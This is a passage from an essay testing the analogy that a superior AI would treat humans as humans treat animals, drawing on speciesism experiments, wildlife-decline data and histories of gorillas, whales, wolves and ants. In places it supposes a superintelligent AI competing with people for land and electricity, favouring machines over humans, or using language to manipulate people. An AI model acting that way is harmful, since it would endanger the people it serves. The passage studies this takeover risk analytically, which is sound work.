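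These explanations also don't refute the arguments some people give for their fears. The Quillette article attributes the fears of Hawking and Elon Musk to evolved paranoia. Such paranoia may well have influenced Hawking, but his argument about resources doesn't depend on it. Answering that argument requires showing that a machine would not compete with humans for what they need, or that people could stop it. Similarly, Russell's gorilla problem would still need an answer even if everyone who repeated it had got the idea from a film.

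Optimists' belief also has a doubtful source. Myers and Everett's participants inferred good motives from intelligence. That inference is risky because intelligence does not by itself make an agent want any particular thing, as Pinker and the writers who most fear superintelligence both accept. Myers and Everett note that today's more capable models do tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. A person who credits the intelligence itself is roughly right about current systems, but she would also trust a more intelligent system whose developers had skipped that training.

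## Whether intelligence is the reason humans rank animals lower

Step 2 of the animal analogy says that humans give animals little weight because animals are less intelligent. This is hard to test in everyday life, because nearly every human is cleverer than any animal. Someone who rescues a neighbour from a fire and leaves the cat behind may be putting humans first or clever creatures first. Psychologists have therefore invented cases in which the two motives lead to different choices, involving chimpanzees as intelligent as people and aliens no cleverer than monkeys.

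### Chimpanzees with human minds

In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues reported six studies of this kind. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,919. Most of the others had failed checks on attention or understanding.

In Study 1a, 250 people read about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees at two levels of ability. At the lower level, they were not self-aware and could not plan ahead. At the higher level, they had some language, could make simple plans and could feel guilt. The instructions stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Participants then judged which of two individuals with a fatal disease they should save if they could save only one. When choosing between a less capable human and a more capable chimpanzee, 66.0% chose the human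 and 13.6% the chimpanzee.

In Study 1b, 253 people considered larger differences. They read that technology might one day raise chimpanzees to human intelligence or beyond, then judged fifteen pairs, which the table groups into five kinds.

| Pair | Saved the first | Equally right to save either | Saved the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, less capable chimpanzee | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Human, equally capable chimpanzee | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
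| Human, more capable chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| More capable human, less capable human | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |
| More capable chimpanzee, less capable chimpanzee | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

The answers fall between those expected if only intelligence mattered and those expected if only species did. If only intelligence mattered, the third row would be the reverse of the first, with most people saving the chimpanzee, and if only species mattered, the first three rows would match. When the chimpanzee was cleverer, 53.3% of people still saved the human. That is not a statistically reliable majority, but it is nearly twice the share who saved the chimpanzee.

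Participants answered on a scale where 1 meant definitely saving the human and 4 meant that either choice was equally right. The average was 2.01 when the human was more capable and 3.26 when the chimpanzee was. If the effects of species and capacity add together, a rough estimate is that being human moved the average about 1.4 points in an individual's favor and being more capable moved it about 0.6, so species counted roughly twice as much. That ratio would change if the gap in intelligence were wider, as it would be between humans and a superior intelligence.

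Step 2 is therefore partly true. Participants gave weight to intelligence, but they prioritized humans mostly because of speciesism. Caviola and colleagues also found signs of a double standard, because participants cared more about differences in intelligence between two chimpanzees than between two humans. In Study 1a, people who agreed more strongly with speciesist statements were more inclined to save the cleverer of two chimpanzees, but no more inclined to save the cleverer of two humans. Someone who ranks animals but not people by intelligence isn't really applying a principle about intelligence.

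### The average member of a species

A defender of step 2 could reply that people judge an individual by what is normal for its species. That would explain why people put a severely disabled human before a clever chimpanzee. Philosophers including Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon have defended versions of this principle. A superior mind that followed it would not rank Newton above other humans for his intelligence.

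Study 2 tested whether ordinary people think this way. Its 559 participants compared humans with monkeys or with imaginary aliens called Atlans. The typical Atlan had a mind like a human's in one version and like a monkey's in the other. Each version included a few exceptional Atlans, so everyone judged both clever and simple individuals. On average, 55.1% put humans before Atlans from the intelligent species and 60.2% put humans before Atlans from the simple one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With fewer than 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, but the effect should have been large if the principle explained why people favour humans.

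A third group put humans before monkeys 85.3% of the time, so even Atlans from the simple species fared much better than monkeys. Study 4 examined this difference with 249 people, who gave typical Atlans and monkeys similar scores for mental capacity and resemblance to humans but saw monkeys as much more clearly animals. Among those who had to choose whom to help, 63.3% put the human before the Atlan and 81.8% put the human before the monkey. Among those asked whether they would actively harm the non-human to help a human, 35.1% would harm the Atlan and 57% would harm the monkey. People may rank a being lower because it is called an animal. Caviola and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, since people may find it harder to imagine an intelligent monkey than an intelligent alien.

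*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. People were more willing to sacrifice a few animals to save many animals than to sacrifice a few humans to save many humans. This was partly because they believed animals suffer and think less, but the difference remained when the animals could suffer and think more than some of the humans. People were most reluctant to sacrifice humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees and pigs, whereas a ranking by intelligence would be unlikely to put dogs above chimpanzees.

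### Should an alien save its own kind?

People who favour humans may believe that members of every species should put their own first, just as a father who saves his own child from a river expects other fathers to save theirs. This view is called species-relativism. Or they may believe that humans matter more, in which case even a chimpanzee ought to save a human over another chimpanzee. Asking people whom the chimpanzee should save distinguishes the two beliefs.

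In Study 3a, 394 people read that an accident had trapped some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of similar ability, and that only one individual could bring them food. If the rescuer was human, 79% thought it should feed the humans. If the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% thought it should feed the chimpanzees. Both majorities fit species-relativism, but the larger majority for feeding the humans suggests that some participants also thought humans mattered more.

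Study 3b replaced the chimpanzees with Atlans, aliens as intelligent as humans, and had 214 participants. When a human rescuer had to choose between a human and an Atlan, 55.8% of participants thought the rescuer should save the human, and nearly all the rest preferred a coin flip. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40.1% thought it should save the Atlan, 46.3% preferred a coin flip and 13.6% thought it should save the human. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, an alien from a different intelligent species, 71.8% thought it should flip a coin. Religious participants were no more likely than others to think humans deserved priority, although Caviola and colleagues had expected them to be.

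Many people think an intelligent alien should save its own kind before an equally intelligent human. They would have trouble objecting if a superior intelligence saved one of its own kind over a human when it could save only one. They could still object if it flooded a valley with people in it, because favoring one's own kind in a rescue doesn't justify killing others for cheap electricity.

### Children and the super smart monkey

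Young children favour humans over animals much less than adults do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults which of two sinking boats they would save (*Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, 2020). When the choice was between one person and one dog, 85% of adults saved the person and 8% the dog. Among the children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one person and a hundred dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person.

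The children and the adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are, so beliefs about intelligence can't explain why the two groups chose so differently. Within each group, though, people who saw a wider gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more.

A later experiment varied species and intelligence separately. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told a story to 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain. The children in the study were aged six to ten. In the story, a magical snowfall had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, but all the characters could feel pain and emotion equally. In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and 1 that everyone saved the monkey.

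| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Smart person or "super smart" monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults clearly preferred the person to an equally smart monkey, which again suggests that they favored their own species. But when the monkey was cleverer than any human, the adults' preference almost disappeared, and the children on average saved the monkey. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing humans with a superior intelligence, and intelligence mattered a great deal in it. Some people are apparently willing to rank themselves below a cleverer creature, so they may naturally expect the creature to agree.

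The samples were small, and the American children's answers were erratic. The 2025 study also found no clear sign that people care more about intelligence in animals than in humans, so the earlier studies' finding of a double standard may not be reliable.

### Thinking less of the animals one eats

People who eat animals have a motive to think poorly of those animals' minds. Many people love some animals and eat others, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. Caviola and colleagues review work by Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and others suggesting that people ease this conflict by denying that the animals they eat can suffer much. This denial is stronger for animals they class as food than for pets, and it leads them to give the food animals lower moral status.

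Here cause and effect run in the opposite order from step 2. Using an animal leads people to think less of its mind. A survey showing that people consider chickens stupid and give them little weight would therefore not show that the belief in their stupidity came first. The same problem affects the finding that people who see animals as less intelligent favour humans more. Even in Study 1a, 41 people rated the chimpanzees' minds below those of the matched humans, although they had just read that the minds were identical. Caviola and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the pattern.

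Still, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) found that people were less willing to approve of eating an animal or an alien after learning that it was intelligent. Their paper's title, *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, suggests that this effect has limits.

People underrate the animals they eat because they are uneasy about eating them. A superior mind that used humans might come to underrate them in the same way, but only if it were uneasy about using them and felt a need to justify itself.

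### Intelligence or consciousness

People may also value intelligence as a sign of something else, such as the capacity to have experiences. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked 652 English-speaking adults to choose which of two groups of imaginary aliens to save from a fire. One group had ten aliens with some ability or physical feature that the other group lacked. If a participant saved those ten, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group. Otherwise, the next participant saw one fewer. Over many participants, the size of the other group settled around the number that people considered equally worth saving.

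In the second experiment, participants valued ten aliens that could tell apart very similar shades of red as much as about sixteen that couldn't. They valued ten aliens that recognised themselves in a mirror as much as between twelve and thirteen that didn't, even though they took self-recognition as the strongest sign of consciousness. Hiding when caught stealing, another common test of self-awareness, added nothing to an alien's value. A third experiment, with 390 people, produced a similar pattern.

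Recognising oneself seems a greater intellectual achievement than telling reds apart, so people were evidently not ranking the aliens by how sophisticated their minds were. The results don't rule out intelligence, because Mazor and colleagues measured beliefs about consciousness, and some participants may have taken sharp perception as a sign of intelligence. Biology also mattered. Participants valued ten aliens with DNA made from the same building blocks as ours about as much as twelve without such DNA.

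These effects were modest. On the scale introduced earlier, where equal concern is *w* = 1, the aliens with poorer colour vision had a weight of about 0.6 compared with the others, which is a discount but far from indifference.

### What a rescue choice leaves out

Most of the experiments measured whom people would save first, which is weak evidence of how much more they value one life than another. Someone who thought a chimpanzee's life was worth 99% of a human's would still save the human every time. Varying the number of lives at stake gives better evidence, but the results don't agree. The adults who saved one person over a hundred dogs appear to value a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a human's. Yet when the Spanish adults in the 2025 study chose between one smart person and five less smart monkeys, they were close to evenly divided. People may value monkeys more than dogs, or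 the two samples may differ, but it would be unwise to infer an exact ratio from either result.

People can put someone first without valuing others less. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which a significant number of people would save their own pet before a foreign tourist. The pet was no more intelligent than the tourist, and presumably few owners thought it had higher moral status, but they were loyal to it.

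Nearly all the participants were American or Spanish, and many took part online for small payments. The preference for humans over animals is widespread. Wilks and colleagues note that it was one of the two strongest in a global study of dilemmas about self-driving cars. That study didn't vary how intelligent the animals were, so it can't show whether people elsewhere prefer humans for the same reasons.

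People also don't always do what they say they would. In an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), participants believed that five mice were about to get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse. Faced with real cages, 84% pressed the button, but only 66% of those who read about the situation said they would. This gap is a reason to be at least as cautious about people's answers on chimpanzees with human minds.

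### What would make a superior mind favour its own kind?

If species matters more than intelligence, lower intelligence alone would not make a superior mind disregard humans. In Study 1a, 67.2% of participants thought it equally right to save either of two humans with different mental capacities. A superior mind with similar attitudes would care for the less intelligent members of its own group, and its regard for humans would depend largely on whether it counted them as members.

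But such a mind might disregard humans even if they were as intelligent as it was. The share of participants who saved the imagined chimpanzees rose only from 1.6% when the chimpanzees were less capable than humans to 28.9% when they were more capable. If a superior mind favored its own kind as much as these participants favored theirs, humans could not win equal treatment by becoming more intelligent.

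Caviola and colleagues suggest that humans favour their species for the same reason they favour their tribe or nation. Loyalty to a group kept people safe and helped them cooperate, so evolution may have selected for it. They admit there is little direct evidence for this. Intelligent aliens could have evolved such loyalty, or a drive for status, but an AI has no ancestors who survived by sticking together.

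The children's answers suggest that biology isn't the only source of speciesism. Wilks and colleagues think that strong speciesism is largely learned, probably in adolescence, when people find out how humans use animals. They found no change between the ages of five and nine and did not test teenagers, so the timing is a guess. If people can learn this preference, an AI trained on human writing might learn it too. Researchers have begun putting similar dilemmas to language models.

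An AI that learned to favour humans would be good for us, but if it instead learned the more general rule that everyone should put their own kind first, it might favour machines.

Careful reasoning might not remove the preference for humans over animals. In *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, Caviola and Capraro encouraged some people to rely on emotion and others on reason, then asked them to divide $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals. The emotional group gave about $55 to humans and the reasoning group about $73. Participants liked humans and animals about equally, but thought humans should matter more morally. A superior mind might also be fond of us and still rank us lower. The experiment doesn't show what a mind with far greater powers of reasoning would conclude, because it only encouraged ordinary people to use one of their existing ways of thinking.

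It is also unclear which group an AI would regard as its own. Biology determines a chimpanzee's group, but an AI might identify with its exact copies, with all machines, or with anyone who can follow an argument. The last group would include humans, and whether the AI identified with it would depend on how people had built and trained the AI.

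## What humans have done to wildlife, and what drove it

Step 1 of the animal analogy, that humans give animals little weight, is a claim about how people behave. The record of what people have done to wild animals tests it better than answers to imaginary dilemmas, which are only indirect evidence. The record also bears on step 2, because if low intelligence were the reason for the harm, the most intelligent animals should have suffered least.

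### How much wildlife is left

WWF reported in its *Living Planet Report 2026* that monitored wildlife populations shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. The figure comes from the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London produces from records of 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. Freshwater populations fell most (85%), followed by those on land (69%) and in the sea (59%).

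It is easy to misread this as a loss of 73% of all wild animals. As Scripps News explained in *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), the index measures the average change in the size of the populations it tracks, which comes to about 2.5% a year. A small population therefore counts for as much as a large one. Suppose an index covered only a million starlings, whose numbers stayed the same, and a hundred frogs, whose numbers fell to ten. The index uses a geometric mean, so it would multiply the two ratios, 1 and 0.1, and take the square root, which is about 0.32. It would show a decline of 68% after the loss of 90 animals out of more than a million. (The real index also weights groups of species by how many species they contain.)

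About half of the populations in the index are stable or growing, so the average decline comes from steep falls in the others. Brian Leung and colleagues (2020) found that fewer than 3% of populations accounted for an earlier estimate that showed a decline of more than half. Without those populations, the global trend was upward. The losses were real, but they were concentrated in fewer populations than the headline figure suggests.

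The total weight of living animals gives a better idea of humans' overall effect. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated that wild land mammals today weigh about a seventh of what they did before a wave of extinctions that began some 50,000 years ago, though they call their figures for the distant past only a crude first step. Human activity contributed to those extinctions, which claimed around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms. According to Our World in Data, there were probably fewer than five million people alive at the time, so humans could do great damage without an industrial economy.

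Later work from the same laboratory gives the present weights in more detail. The table uses figures from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023).

| Mammals | Combined weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Cattle alone | 420 |
| Pigs alone | nearly 40 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Domestic dogs | about 20 |

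Other ecologists dispute the estimate for wild land mammals. In their *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues report that a rival method gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, a total they consider unreasonably high. Even that total is less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, more than three times as much as now. Yet Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of mammals is about four times what it was before humans transformed it, because people have bred so many cattle, pigs and other livestock. The total alone therefore does not show the decline in wild mammals.

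### What people wanted

The most thorough ranking of the causes of decline comes from work for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that advises on the state of nature. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened more than 45,000 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two causes of damage in the same setting, so a cause could not rank higher merely because scientists had studied it more.

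Changes in land and sea use ranked first among the causes of harm to wildlife, mostly through the expansion and intensification of farming. Direct exploitation, mainly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, was a close second, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pollution ranked third. Climate change and invasive species had done significantly less harm than the top two. In the oceans, exploitation ranked first. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order, so the ranking is a poor guide to any particular species.

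The two main causes suggest different motives. A farmer who clears a forest wants the land and would be just as pleased to find it empty, like Wells's Martians, whereas a fisherman wants the fish themselves. The ranking doesn't list hatred of animals, but it could include killings done out of hatred, since a wolf shot for that reason would count as hunted.

The ranking also doesn't show how much people cared about the animals. A farmer may clear his forest without thinking about the monkeys, or he may feel sorry for them and clear it anyway because he has children to feed. The histories of particular animals give more evidence of this.

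### Gorillas

Every country where gorillas live in the wild forbids killing them. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues (2018) combined a decade of surveys and found that gorilla numbers were still falling by 2.7% a year in the forests of western equatorial Africa, where most of the world's gorillas live. They estimated that about 360,000 remained there. Roughly 80% of the region's gorillas and chimpanzees lived outside protected areas.

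Hunting is one cause. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. Hunters near villages mostly pursue larger ground-dwelling mammals for food and income, but the spread of guns also threatens primates. Many of these communities have no tradition of rearing livestock, keep their animals as insurance against hard times, or can't get other meat. People who kill a gorilla in these circumstances are using it and need not have a low opinion of it. They are less free to spare it than a supermarket shopper is to spare a pig.

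Disease is another cause. Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues (2006) estimated that an Ebola outbreak killed about 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo. The virus occurs naturally in the region's wildlife, so human attitudes may have had little to do with those deaths.

Mountain gorillas, which live on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, have done much better. Censuses of the Virunga volcanoes found about 250 of them in 1981 and 604 in 2015–16. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) found that over four decades, the groups there that were used to people, which had daily guards and veterinary care, grew by about 4% a year, while the other groups shrank slightly.

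All these gorillas are about equally intelligent, so their intelligence can't explain why some recovered and others did not. It may have helped indirectly. Tourists will pay Rwanda $1,500 for an hour with gorillas, partly because gorillas resemble us, including in the intelligence people see in them, and that money helps pay for guards. But most gorillas live where no tourists go. Russell was right that gorillas' future depends on human decisions, although many of those decisions are about timber, minerals or food.

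### Whales

Whalers hunted whales for oil, which was used first in lamps and later in soap and margarine. They also wanted meat and baleen, the flexible plates some whales use to filter food. Robert Rocha and colleagues (2014) estimated that industrial whaling killed 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, the combined weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million today, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century.

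This was an especially destructive form of mere use. A whaling captain had little reason to let a whale go, because he had no claim on it the following year and a rival would probably kill it. An egg farmer, by contrast, keeps his hens alive because he will own next year's eggs. The whaling nations set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage the hunt, but for years it allowed them to take far more whales than the populations could sustain.

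The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and the moratorium took effect in the 1985–86 season. Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted whales commercially since then. The Weizmann researchers describe the recovery of the great whales as a whole as very partial. But Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimate that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have risen from about 450 in the 1950s to around 25,000, close to their number before whaling.

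Whales' intelligence helped them at least once before it led people to sympathize with them. Hal Whitehead and colleagues (2021) studied the logbooks of American whaling ships in the nineteenth-century North Pacific and found that the rate at which whalers struck sperm whales fell by 58% within a few years of the whalers' arrival in a region. The whales had most likely learned from one another how to avoid the boats. They had no such success against steamships and explosive harpoons.

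Sympathy for whales grew later, as a record of humpback songs, released in 1970, became a bestseller and campaigners emphasized whales' intelligence and social lives. This sympathy probably helped win the vote for the whaling moratorium. But by then whales were scarce and manufacturers had cheaper substitutes for whale oil, so governments were giving up a small industry. The sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal, but this did not protect it in the 1930s, when the industry was large.

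### Wolves

People killed wolves both because they hated them and because wolves ate their sheep. The Massachusetts Bay Colony introduced a bounty on wolves in 1630, and from 1915 the United States government employed its own hunters. These hunters and others shot, trapped and poisoned wolves and dug pups out of their dens. By the middle of the twentieth century, wolves had almost disappeared from the United States outside Alaska and northern Minnesota.

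Ranchers had a real conflict with wolves over livestock, and it was worse where people had already killed the wolves' wild prey. But ranchers and their supporters often spoke as if the wolf were a criminal, though a wolf can't be guilty of anything. Theodore Roosevelt called it "the beast of waste and desolation". Such language is about as close as people have come to treating wildlife with contempt in the strict sense.

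Some wolves were hunted harder because they were intelligent. The naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton went to New Mexico in the 1890s to catch a wolf known as Lobo, who had avoided so many traps and poisoned baits that the bounty on him had reached $1,000. Seton eventually caught him by using the body of his mate as a lure. He came to admire Lobo's cleverness, though too late to save him, and spent much of his later life defending wild animals.

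Attitudes in the United States changed too. Wolves gained federal protection in the 1970s, and in 1995 and 1996 the government released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone, where the last had died in the 1920s. Their descendants and those of wolves released in Idaho have spread across several states. In Europe, where wolves mostly returned by themselves once people stopped killing so many, Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues (2025) counted at least 21,500 in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier. These recoveries followed changes in how people treated wolves, which were no more intelligent than before and still killed sheep.

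### Ants

Ants are the usual example of beings too lowly to matter, and they are thriving. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues (2022) estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. These ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, compared with 9 million for wild mammals and wild birds combined, by Bar-On and colleagues' figures.

Most people are indifferent to ants most of the time. Ants survive this indifference because they are small and breed quickly, and many species do well in lawns or under pavements. People harm ants mainly as a side effect of farming and building, or when ants get into a kitchen. Fire ants are an exception because they sting people and damage crops, and Americans spend a great deal of money trying to kill them.

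Ants as a group have not suffered for their low intelligence, and being smarter would hardly have helped an ant under a digger. But their abundance does not prove that they are safe, because researchers count very few ant species. The Living Planet Index, for example, covers only vertebrates. If a rare ant species in a cleared forest went extinct, there is a good chance nobody would know.

Ants are also a poor guide to what indifference would mean for a large animal. A gorilla needs many square kilometres of forest and usually has one baby every four or five years. People are much more like gorillas in this respect, because they need farmland, clean water and a tolerable climate.

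### What people give up for animals

Humans give animals some weight, since they spend a good deal on them for reasons other than their own benefit. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Protected Planet Report 2024*, protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean. Governments agreed in 2022 to raise both to 30% by 2030. Some of these areas get little protection in practice, but Penny Langhammer and colleagues (2024) reviewed trials of conservation measures and found that about two-thirds had improved the state of nature or slowed its decline.

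The 2026 *Living Planet Report* contains several successes of this kind. Scripps News lists wild tigers, which increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025, and green sea turtles, which moved from "endangered" to "least concern" after 50 years of work in some 80 countries. People protected the turtles' beaches, dimmed coastal lights and persuaded fishing fleets to use gear that turtles could escape from. The fleets still fish, but they have accepted some inconvenience to spare an animal they don't want to catch, as we would expect of people who discount turtles' interests without ignoring them.

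The same report estimates that in 2023 about $220 billion went to protecting or restoring nature and $7.3 trillion to activities that harm it, roughly 33 times as much. This ratio doesn't directly measure how little people care, because almost none of the larger sum was spent for the sake of doing harm, and some of the smaller sum serves people too. For example, people welcome the recovery of Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna from overfishing partly because they want to eat the fish.

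Some laws go further and recognise that animals have interests of their own. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, requires the European Union and its members to pay full regard to animals' welfare "since animals are sentient beings", with exceptions for religious rites and cultural traditions. The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have taken proper account of how a policy might harm animals. The responsible minister must respond to each report in Parliament within three months.

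The British act covers all vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. The government added the last two groups after Jonathan Birch and colleagues (2021) reviewed some 300 scientific studies for evidence that these animals can feel. Octopuses are known for their intelligence and crabs aren't, but the act covers both because its test is whether an animal can feel pain or pleasure, so step 2 doesn't fit this law at all.

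However, the act doesn't prohibit anything. A minister can read the committee's report, agree that a policy will hurt animals and adopt it anyway. British farmers still send about a billion chickens to slaughter each year. The law obliges ministers to give some weight to chickens' welfare, but in practice they usually give more weight to the price of chicken.

### Knowledge, wealth and distance

The best evidence on how attitudes to wildlife are changing comes from American surveys by Michael Manfredo, Tara Teel and colleagues. The researchers distinguish domination values from mutualism values. People with domination values think wildlife exists for human benefit and that people should manage it accordingly. People with mutualism values see animals as part of their community, deserving care and something like rights.

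A 2018 survey of nearly 44,000 people across all fifty states classed 35% as mutualists and 28% as traditionalists, who hold mainly domination values. Another 21% scored high on both outlooks and 15% on neither. In the western states, where the same questions were asked in 2004, the share of traditionalists had fallen by about six percentage points and the share of mutualists had risen by about five. The change is modest, and it concerns what people say rather than what they do.

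Mutualism was more common in states with higher incomes, more education and larger cities. Manfredo and colleagues think this is because people who no longer hunt for food or guard herds are freer to see animals as companions. They also suggest that city dwellers, who know animals mostly from pets and films, are more likely to attribute human thoughts to them. If so, part of the new concern for wildlife comes from the same anthropomorphism that leads people to expect contempt from machines.

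Wealth also has an effect that harms animals. Manfred Lenzen and colleagues (2012) traced about 30% of threats to species to international trade, much of it in goods such as coffee and timber that richer countries import. A person in Berlin may be fonder of monkeys than a farmer in Brazil and still cause more of their forest to be cleared by buying these goods.

Knowledge has sometimes made a clear difference, as with the crabs in the British act, but it doesn't reliably do so. Franck Courchamp and colleagues (2018) identified the ten animals that the Western public finds most charismatic, including the tiger, the elephant, the gorilla and the wolf. Many people didn't realise that these animals were in danger, and Courchamp and colleagues suggest that seeing them constantly in advertisements and toy shops makes them seem plentiful. A rancher who opposes the return of wolves may know far more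 about them than most people who want them back.

Distance from conflict appears to matter more for wolves. In 2020 Colorado voted very narrowly to reintroduce them. Support came largely from the cities around Denver, while most western counties, where the wolves were to go, voted against. Sabrina Dressel and colleagues (2015), combining surveys from across Europe, found that people's attitudes to wolves became less favourable the longer they had lived alongside them, while attitudes to bears improved over time.

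These findings are mixed evidence about how a superior intelligence would treat humans. It would know a great deal about them and might have enough resources to spare them while giving up little. But an AI that wanted the same land, water and electricity as people would be more like the rancher than the Denver voter.

### Which animals fare well

Animals that people eat are by far the most numerous large mammals on Earth, though many have bad lives. Deer and boar make up almost half the total weight of wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data. The Weizmann Institute of Science attributes the success of white-tailed deer and wild boar partly to human activity, and notes that people in some areas now regard them as pests. Ants thrive because they need little that humans want. Mountain gorillas and green turtles have recovered because particular people spent decades protecting them.

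The animals that do worst tend to be large, slow to breed and good to eat, or to need land that people want for something else. Intelligence offers little protection and may even be a handicap. Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues (2016) compared 474 mammal species and found that those with larger brains for their size were more vulnerable to extinction. The effect was entirely indirect, arising because these mammals have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and young that take longer to wean, so they replace their losses more slowly.

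Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and the finding covers extinction risk, not how well animals live. Still, it doesn't fit the idea that humans spare animals in proportion to their intelligence. The evidence fits Step 1 better, provided that "little" doesn't mean "none". People have repeatedly harmed animals for modest gains, though they have also given up such gains to protect them.

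No single attitude accounts for these results. People used both pigs and blue whales, but pigs spread around the world because farmers could profit from keeping their animals alive. Whalers could not, and they nearly emptied the Southern Ocean of blue whales. People have been indifferent both to ants, which still number in the quadrillions, and to the many forest species that have lost their habitat to farms. People hated wolves for centuries and almost exterminated them, but wolves survived in Canada and a few other places until enough people had changed their minds.

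## Whether humans would stand to a superior mind as animals stand to humans

According to step 3 of the animal analogy, a superior intelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to animals. As far as intelligence goes, this is true by definition. But people's treatment of wildlife has depended less on an animal's intelligence than on what they wanted from it, how fast it bred and whether anyone cared enough to protect it. Step 3 therefore supports a prediction only if the two relations are also alike in ways like these. Critics point to several differences: humans can talk, humans would have made the AI, and an AI need not be hungry or competitive.

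### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans are often told that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could provide useful services that nobody can get by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels, carrying glue to small cracks, or leaving a kitchen before somebody poisons them. She therefore rejects the usual explanation for why we don't trade with them, which is that ants have nothing we want and that we could take it if they did.

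She also estimated what ants would charge for cleaning. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and $5 might persuade them to stop foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony could carry away about 70 grams a day, more than she would expect to find in crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Her figures are guesses, but a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour, so the ants would still be cheaper if they charged five times as much.

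Grace thinks the real obstacle is communication. People have no way of explaining a job to ants or offering to pay for it, and an ant may not remember a promise long enough to keep it five minutes later. An AI could talk to us, and it wouldn't need to explain its most difficult ideas to make a deal. If we could talk to ants, "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough. *Comparative advantage and AI* describes a similar hypothetical deal with mosquitoes, in which people supply stored blood and the mosquitoes stop biting.

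An important difference between humans and the ants under a building site is that humans can talk. A builder who wouldn't move the building to save the ants might still wait an hour for them to leave if he could ask them to. A superior mind could ask humans to move, and humans could explain what they need, which a gorilla can't do. But language would also make humans easier to manipulate. A sheep that understood English could negotiate with the farmer, but the farmer could also persuade it to get into the lorry to the slaughterhouse.

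Grace admits that the comparison is less favourable to humans in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI may eventually do everything that people can. She expects humans to have some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, though that offer is worth something only if it has somewhere else to go.

A bargain also depends on the stronger party keeping its word after it gets what it wants. In an interview with Rob Wiblin about living with superintelligent AI, the philosopher Will MacAskill said he wants institutions that would let humans and AIs make credible contracts with each other. Such contracts would protect people as long as the institutions could enforce them against the AI, or the AI had its own reasons to honour them.

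### Trade does not guarantee a living

Economists since David Ricardo have known that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. They gain when each does the work in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning the work for which it gives up less other work than the other party would. Some people infer that there will always be work for humans, however capable machines become.

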